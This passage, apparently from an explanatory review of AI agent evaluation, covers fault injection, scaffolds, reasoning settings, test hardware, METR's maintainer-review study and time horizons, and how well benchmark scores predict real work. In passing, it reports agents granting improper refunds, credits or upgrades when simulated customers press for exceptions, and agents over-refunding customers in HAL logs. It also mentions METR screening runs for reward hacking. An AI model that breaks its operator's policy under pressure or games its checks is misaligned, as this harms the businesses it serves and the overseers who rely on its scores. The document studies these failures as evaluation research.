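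All nine models did worse on silent faults, which came without error messages, than on faults with error messages. The average loss was 14.1 points on silent faults and 4.9 on the others. Hu and colleagues also conclude that silent faults are harder than a mixture of the two kinds, but those averages differ by only one point, and five of the nine models did worse on the mixture.

Agents completed fewer tasks when each run contained more faults. Under mixed faults, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5 percent of tasks with one fault per run and 60.2 percent with four.

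Kraishan (2026) measured noticing and recovery separately in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* to find out whether agents miss silent faults or notice them but handle them badly. Six models attempted 24 tasks involving files, trading, travel booking and similar work, in 1,920 total runs. In four of the five conditions, the software injected one fault partway through the run: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value in the correct format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent.

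Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs with an error message and 58.8 percent of runs with a silently wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of cases where the call had worked, so some of the wrong values they seemed to detect may have been false alarms. Agents detected the three kinds of fault with an error message at almost the same rate, even though these faults require different responses.

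A language model read the agent's next message to judge whether the agent had noticed the problem, and its judgments agreed only moderately well with a person's (κ = 0.69). An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. The models tested were also older or smaller ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

To measure recovery, Kraishan checked whether a run with a fault left the environment in the same state as a run by the same model without one. Two runs without any fault matched in only 63.3 percent of cases. The rate was 59.6 percent after a timeout and 39.9 percent with a missing tool, the only fault that clearly lowered it. Any study of faults needs this kind of baseline to separate their effects from ordinary variation.

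Silently wrong values also had no clear effect on the final state, which matched in 60.4 percent of runs, whereas silent faults lowered scores in *OccuBench* by 14 points. Differences between the tests could explain this. Kraishan injected one fault and compared only the state of the environment, so an agent that read a wrong balance and reported it to the user could still get full marks. *OccuBench* injected more faults and graded each run against a list of criteria.

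In Kraishan's tests, telling the agent to check the result of every call did not change how often it noticed problems, though only two models from one family received this instruction. Models that reason at length before acting noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their counterparts without such reasoning, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally well. Checking values in software before they reach the agent may therefore be a better defence than asking the agent to check them.

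Gupta tested types of fault separately on the 20 simple tasks, with 80 runs for each type. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with incomplete responses and 75 with rate limits (requests refused because there were too many). Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but the largest gap is only four runs, which chance could easily produce. Nearly all the runs succeeded, so the test was too easy to show whether incomplete responses are a serious problem.

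### Scaffolds and cost

The evaluator's choices can also change the conditions. Kapoor and colleagues used HAL to run nine models on nine benchmarks with several scaffolds. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

No scaffold was best for every model. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI models were more accurate with SeeAct. A leaderboard that uses only one of these scaffolds therefore favours one company's models.

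Scaffolds written for a particular benchmark were usually more accurate than HAL's Generalist, in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The Generalist was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons. These results don't include the airline tasks, where many of the Generalist's runs never reached the grader.

Cost and accuracy were only loosely related. On Online Mind2Web, Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points. HAL counted some costs twice, but halving only the larger figure would still leave it more than four times the smaller. Kapoor and colleagues also plot the best accuracy available at each price, and the most expensive run was on that curve for only one of the nine benchmarks.

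### Does more reasoning raise the score?

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. In HAL, raising it gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract describes this as reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If the setting made no difference, about half of the comparisons would still show lower accuracy by chance. Some of the benchmarks are also small. A score near 50 percent on 50 airline tasks, for example, has a standard error of 7 points.

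Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 completed 54.7 percent of the *OccuBench* tasks with no reasoning and 82.2 percent at the highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 70.2 percent at its lowest setting to 73.8 percent at its highest, a difference that could be due to chance.

The studies may not conflict. HAL tested older models, and its high setting for Claude allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The GPT-5.2 comparison covers a much wider range, from no reasoning to the maximum. The difference between reasoning settings can be larger than the difference between models. Without reasoning, the model that led *OccuBench* would have ranked near the bottom, so a score should be reported with its reasoning setting.

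### Machines and simulators

A coding agent installs software and runs its own tests on the test machine, so a larger machine can raise its score. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Segato (2026) of Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

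According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic compared six setups. Up to about three times the resources that a task specifies, extra capacity mainly prevented spurious crashes. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before. Adding resources therefore makes the test fairer at first, but eventually changes what it measures. An agent that tries a memory-hungry approach will pass on one machine and fail on another with less memory, and both results are correct for the machine used.

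Segato recommends doubting any leaderboard lead of less than 3 points until the setups are documented and matched. That threshold is too low for single runs on a benchmark of this size, because chance variation in the choice of tasks and between runs can produce a larger lead even when the machines are matched.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose a level that did not affect the results. Models still differed in token use, with Claude Sonnet 5 using 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run and Opus 5 using 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 also sometimes reached the time limit or the maximum reply length.

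Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks are included in a score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of technical difficulties. The 23 missing tasks are 4.6 percent of the benchmark, enough to affect a close comparison if they are unusually easy or hard.

When a language model simulates the environment, replacing that model can change the scores more than any of these choices. Hu and colleagues ran eight agents with three different simulators. The agents averaged 67.9 percent with Gemini 3 Flash, 63.4 percent with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3 percent with GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was the best agent among the models. In the hospital task, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. As the simulator, GPT-5.2 invented two extra empty rooms, the agent used one of them, and the run failed.

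### Do rankings hold when scores move?

A buyer who only wants the best agent may not mind if scores shift, as long as the ranking stays the same. With the Gemini and Qwen simulators, 24 of the 28 pairs of agents were in the same order, and the exceptions were all in the middle of the ranking.

Rankings also changed little when researchers repaired the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found and fixed defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. The τ-bench repairs, by contrast, changed which of three models came first.

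A high correlation over many agents mostly reflects the large gaps between strong and weak agents. If 18 of the 19 agents in a ranking swapped places in neighbouring pairs, the correlation would still be 0.98. Someone choosing between the top two could therefore get a different answer from each version of the benchmark.

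## Do benchmark scores predict performance in real work?

A company that sees an agent score 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified might expect it to fix 80 percent of the company's own bugs. That only follows under four conditions:

- The benchmark's tasks resemble the company's in kind and difficulty.
- The grader accepts the work that the company would accept and rejects the rest.
- The agent has similar tools, users and chances to revise in both places.
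- The company knows what failures cost, because the other 20 percent could be a nuisance or a disaster.

Caban uses the term *predictive validity*, from psychological testing, for how well a score predicts performance in deployment. A score may predict the *level* of performance, so that 80 percent on the test means about 80 percent at work. Or it may predict only the *order*, so that the higher-scoring agent is also the more useful one. Knowing the order is enough to choose between two agents, but a company deciding whether to let any agent work unsupervised also needs to know the level.

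### Would the maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from projects whose maintainers decide which code changes to merge (accept into the project), so their decisions are a natural outside standard for the benchmark. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which such maintainers reviewed the agents' work.

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. It used existing runs by five models on 95 tasks from these projects, 475 attempts in all. The maintainers reviewed the 265 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, plus 31 that had failed. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. The projects' usual automatic checks didn't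 work on the old versions of the code, so the maintainers reviewed the changes without them.

Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68 percent, though on average they rated the human changes as 90 percent of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore treats 68 percent as the realistic maximum and divides the agents' results by it.

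The published figures imply that the agents passed the tests in 56 percent of attempts and that the maintainers would have merged 21 percent. Adjusting the merge rate by dividing it by 0.68 raises it to about 31 percent. METR puts the adjusted gap at 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

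METR's error estimates leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, which comes from only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be between 55 and 81 percent. At those extremes the gap would be about 18 or 30 points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. The 31 failed changes covered 27 tasks, and METR found one task where the tests had rejected valid work. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which found flaws in at least 16 percent of the benchmark's tasks, because one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19 percent, and a flawed task doesn't always produce a wrong verdict.

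### Why the maintainers said no

METR grouped the rejections by their main reason, apart from a few with no recorded reason. From most to least serious, the reasons were:

- *Core functionality*: the change doesn't fix the problem, or it has bugs.
- *Breaks other code*: the change fixes the problem but damages something else in the project.
- *Code quality*: the change works, but it is wordy, badly styled or out of keeping with the project's standards.

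When a change passes the tests despite a core functionality problem, the result is a false pass. But if a maintainer rejects a change for its style, the tests were still right to pass it as a bug fix, because it did what the task asked and the maintainer was applying a different standard.

The reasons changes failed differed between models. Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 3.7 Sonnet also had more changes that passed the tests and still failed on core functionality. Maintainers accepted hardly any more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, although many of Opus 4's attempts fell short only on quality, whereas 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality.

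GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of tasks (61 and 63 of 95), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models at code quality. A buyer who compared only the test scores would have missed this difference, which matters to anyone who has to maintain the code.

METR found only weak evidence that the gap is growing. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap appeared in all three projects, but in scikit-learn it narrowed over time.

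The study is also limited to one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model dates from September 2025. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written changes. Most importantly, the agents had only one attempt, while human contributors normally get comments on a rejected change and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The result applies to agents that submit their first attempt, as they do in the benchmark.

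A team that sends an agent's work back has to spend time reviewing it. METR suggests measuring how long it takes to finish a change with and without an agent. In an earlier study from 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could resolve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

### How a time horizon works

A score of 80 percent is weak evidence of how much work an agent can take on, since the tasks might each take a person five minutes or five days. METR therefore also measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this number is calculated.

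METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt most of the tasks. It averages their successful times, using the geometric mean, and relies on estimates where it has no good measurement. The agent attempts each task six times. After checking the runs for reward hacking, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical agent with h = 2 hours and b = 1, the curve gives these predictions.

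| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 73 seconds | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The same agent has a horizon of two hours at 50 percent success, half an hour at 80 percent, and just over a minute at 99 percent. METR doesn't report the 99 percent figure for real agents, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

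A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take METR's human professionals, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knows the project might finish much sooner. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can do two hours of an employee's ordinary work.

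The curve also averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for the agent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a user couldn't work out which of those tasks to give the agent from human completion time alone.

### From one hour to 27

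The longest horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). The pace then picked up, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours, and Cotra guessed that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

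That estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them were estimated, not measured. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its tasks. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do.

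METR then added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours and the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

Two independent analyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of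 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same doubling time can represent different amounts of progress at different horizon lengths.

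### Work without an automatic check

METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can grade. Most jobs also involve vague requests, other people and results that nobody can grade by formula. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole.

The choice of benchmark tasks probably favours the models. The easiest tasks to put in a benchmark are those whose results software can check, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks like these.

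METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In June, Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness on an open-ended research task, making poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

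Models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A design can reach the bar without being useful to METR's own staff, so the bar is presumably lower than usefulness. Without an automatic check, the rating depends on the judges' standard, and a change in that standard could look like a change in the models. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

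### Agents on a company's own tasks

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by testing agents on its own work and judging the results as it would judge an employee's. Epoch AI did this with six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its overall ranking of AI capabilities. Epoch AI is a small organisation with an unusual line of work, so the result may not apply elsewhere, and an agent that falls short of this standard can still help an employee a great deal.

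OpenAI looked at the tasks its researchers delegate to agents and found that agents complete 46 percent of those that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On METR's tasks, the best public models have about the same success rate on work that takes a person 27 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examines where its agents' performance remains uneven.

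Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) had announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports are consistent, because an agent can complete a three-day task and still fail more than half of the shorter ones it receives, especially if many of those are not well defined.

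Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart differs enormously from real work. METR hasn't tested every model, so Naam estimated the missing horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam's ratios for that month imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

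These ratios overstate how far METR's measurements are off. The numerator is an extrapolation from another index, and METR had warned that its older tasks couldn't measure horizons that long. The ratios also depend heavily on the choice of an 80 percent success rate. If the 12-minute figure and the 46 percent figure describe the same agents, success at OpenAI falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50 percent at a little over two hours. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times that, which is still a big difference but much smaller than those in Naam's headline comparisons.

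Some real requests are also impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete. If 15 percent are like this, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent are, no agent can reach 80 percent, so none can have an 80% horizon of any length. METR's tasks are well specified by design, so they measure ability better, but a company planning its staffing also has to account for requests that nobody can complete.

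The internal success rate also depends on which tasks people delegate. OpenAI's September report describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex work as the agents improve. If the time a person would need doesn't fully reflect the added complexity, the success rate will understate the models' progress. But the evidence on the level of performance, as opposed to progress, consistently indicates that agents do considerably worse on delegated work than on benchmark tasks that would take a person equally long.

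### Customers who don't behave like the simulation

When an agent is tested on customer service, the customer's behavior is one of the test conditions. Some customers will argue with an agent until it gives them something the company's policy forbids.

Kirgis and colleagues found the fourfold difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have similar τ-bench scores, on 13 of the 25 sound airline tasks. In these 13 tasks, the simulated customer is told to press for an exception to the rules. A model judge identified the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

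The exact ratio may not mean much, because it comes from only thirteen tasks and two old models. How much such a difference matters also depends on how many customers are persistent. Suppose one agent gives in to 5 percent of persistent customers and another to 20 percent. If 1,000 of an airline's 10,000 customers are persistent, the agents make 50 and 200 improper payments. If customers learn that arguing works and 5,000 of them try it, the agents make 250 and 1,000. A benchmark doesn't measure this effect, because its share of persistent customers is fixed.

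Real customers also write differently from simulated ones. Caban describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that repeated τ-bench's shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agents' performance on challenging tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would make the simulated scores match the real ones.

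Speakers of African American Vernacular English also had consistently lower success rates with the agents than speakers of Standard American English, and the simulation was less accurate for them. A company could therefore see the average success rate it expected while its agent served some customers much worse.

### Costs that an average hides

Even a perfectly accurate success rate doesn't show whether an agent is worth using. Let B be the benefit of a success, L the average loss from a failure and p the success rate. The agent is worth using, leaving aside its running costs, if

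p × B > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (B + L)

On a job where a success saves $10 and a failure costs $10, an agent has to succeed more than half the time to save money. If a failure costs $190 instead, it has to succeed more than 95% of the time. A 50% time horizon is useful for the first job but helps a manager very little with the second.

The average loss can also depend on rare events. Two support agents might each complete 950 of 1,000 requests, saving $10 on each one. The first passes all 50 of its failures to a colleague, at a cost of $10 each, and the company gains $9,000. The second passes on 49 of its failures but issues a batch of wrong refunds in the remaining one, which costs $20,000, and the company loses almost $11,000. Both agents have a success rate of 95 percent. If the expensive mistake happens once in 1,000 requests, a single run through τ-bench's 50 airline tasks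 has only about a 5 percent chance of including it.

Kirgis and colleagues cite test logs from HAL in which agents refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount.

Passes can differ in value too. Caban cites a study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the right outcome is often to leave the booking unchanged. GPT-4o scored slightly lower in the original τ-bench paper, at 35 percent, but would presumably be more useful to an airline because it helped some of the customers who were entitled to a change.

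### What higher scores do predict

There is better evidence that benchmark scores predict which agents are better, at least where the scores are far apart. METR warns against reading its maintainer study as a reason to ignore benchmarks. Its published counts suggest that test scores rose by about 28 points a year over the period. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, at around 18 points a year, so agents with higher scores generally wrote acceptable code more often.

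Benchmarks also have enough in common for researchers to combine them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models over time, which would be of little use if their rankings of the models were unrelated. However, agreement among benchmarks only shows that they measure something in common. It could be general ability, or it could partly be skill at the short, well-specified tasks that many benchmarks use.

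Use of agents has grown along with their scores. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that the agents now succeed more often even though the tasks have become more complex. It also found that the researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments. People who see the results first-hand are unlikely to keep delegating more work to agents that don't help them. But OpenAI sells these agents and its staff are encouraged to use them, and the company doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these measures have increased.

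An experiment can measure how much a model helps separately from how enthusiastic people are about it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI. It was also a pilot with a single task, and because the goal was to minimise a running time, that task was closer to a benchmark than most research is.
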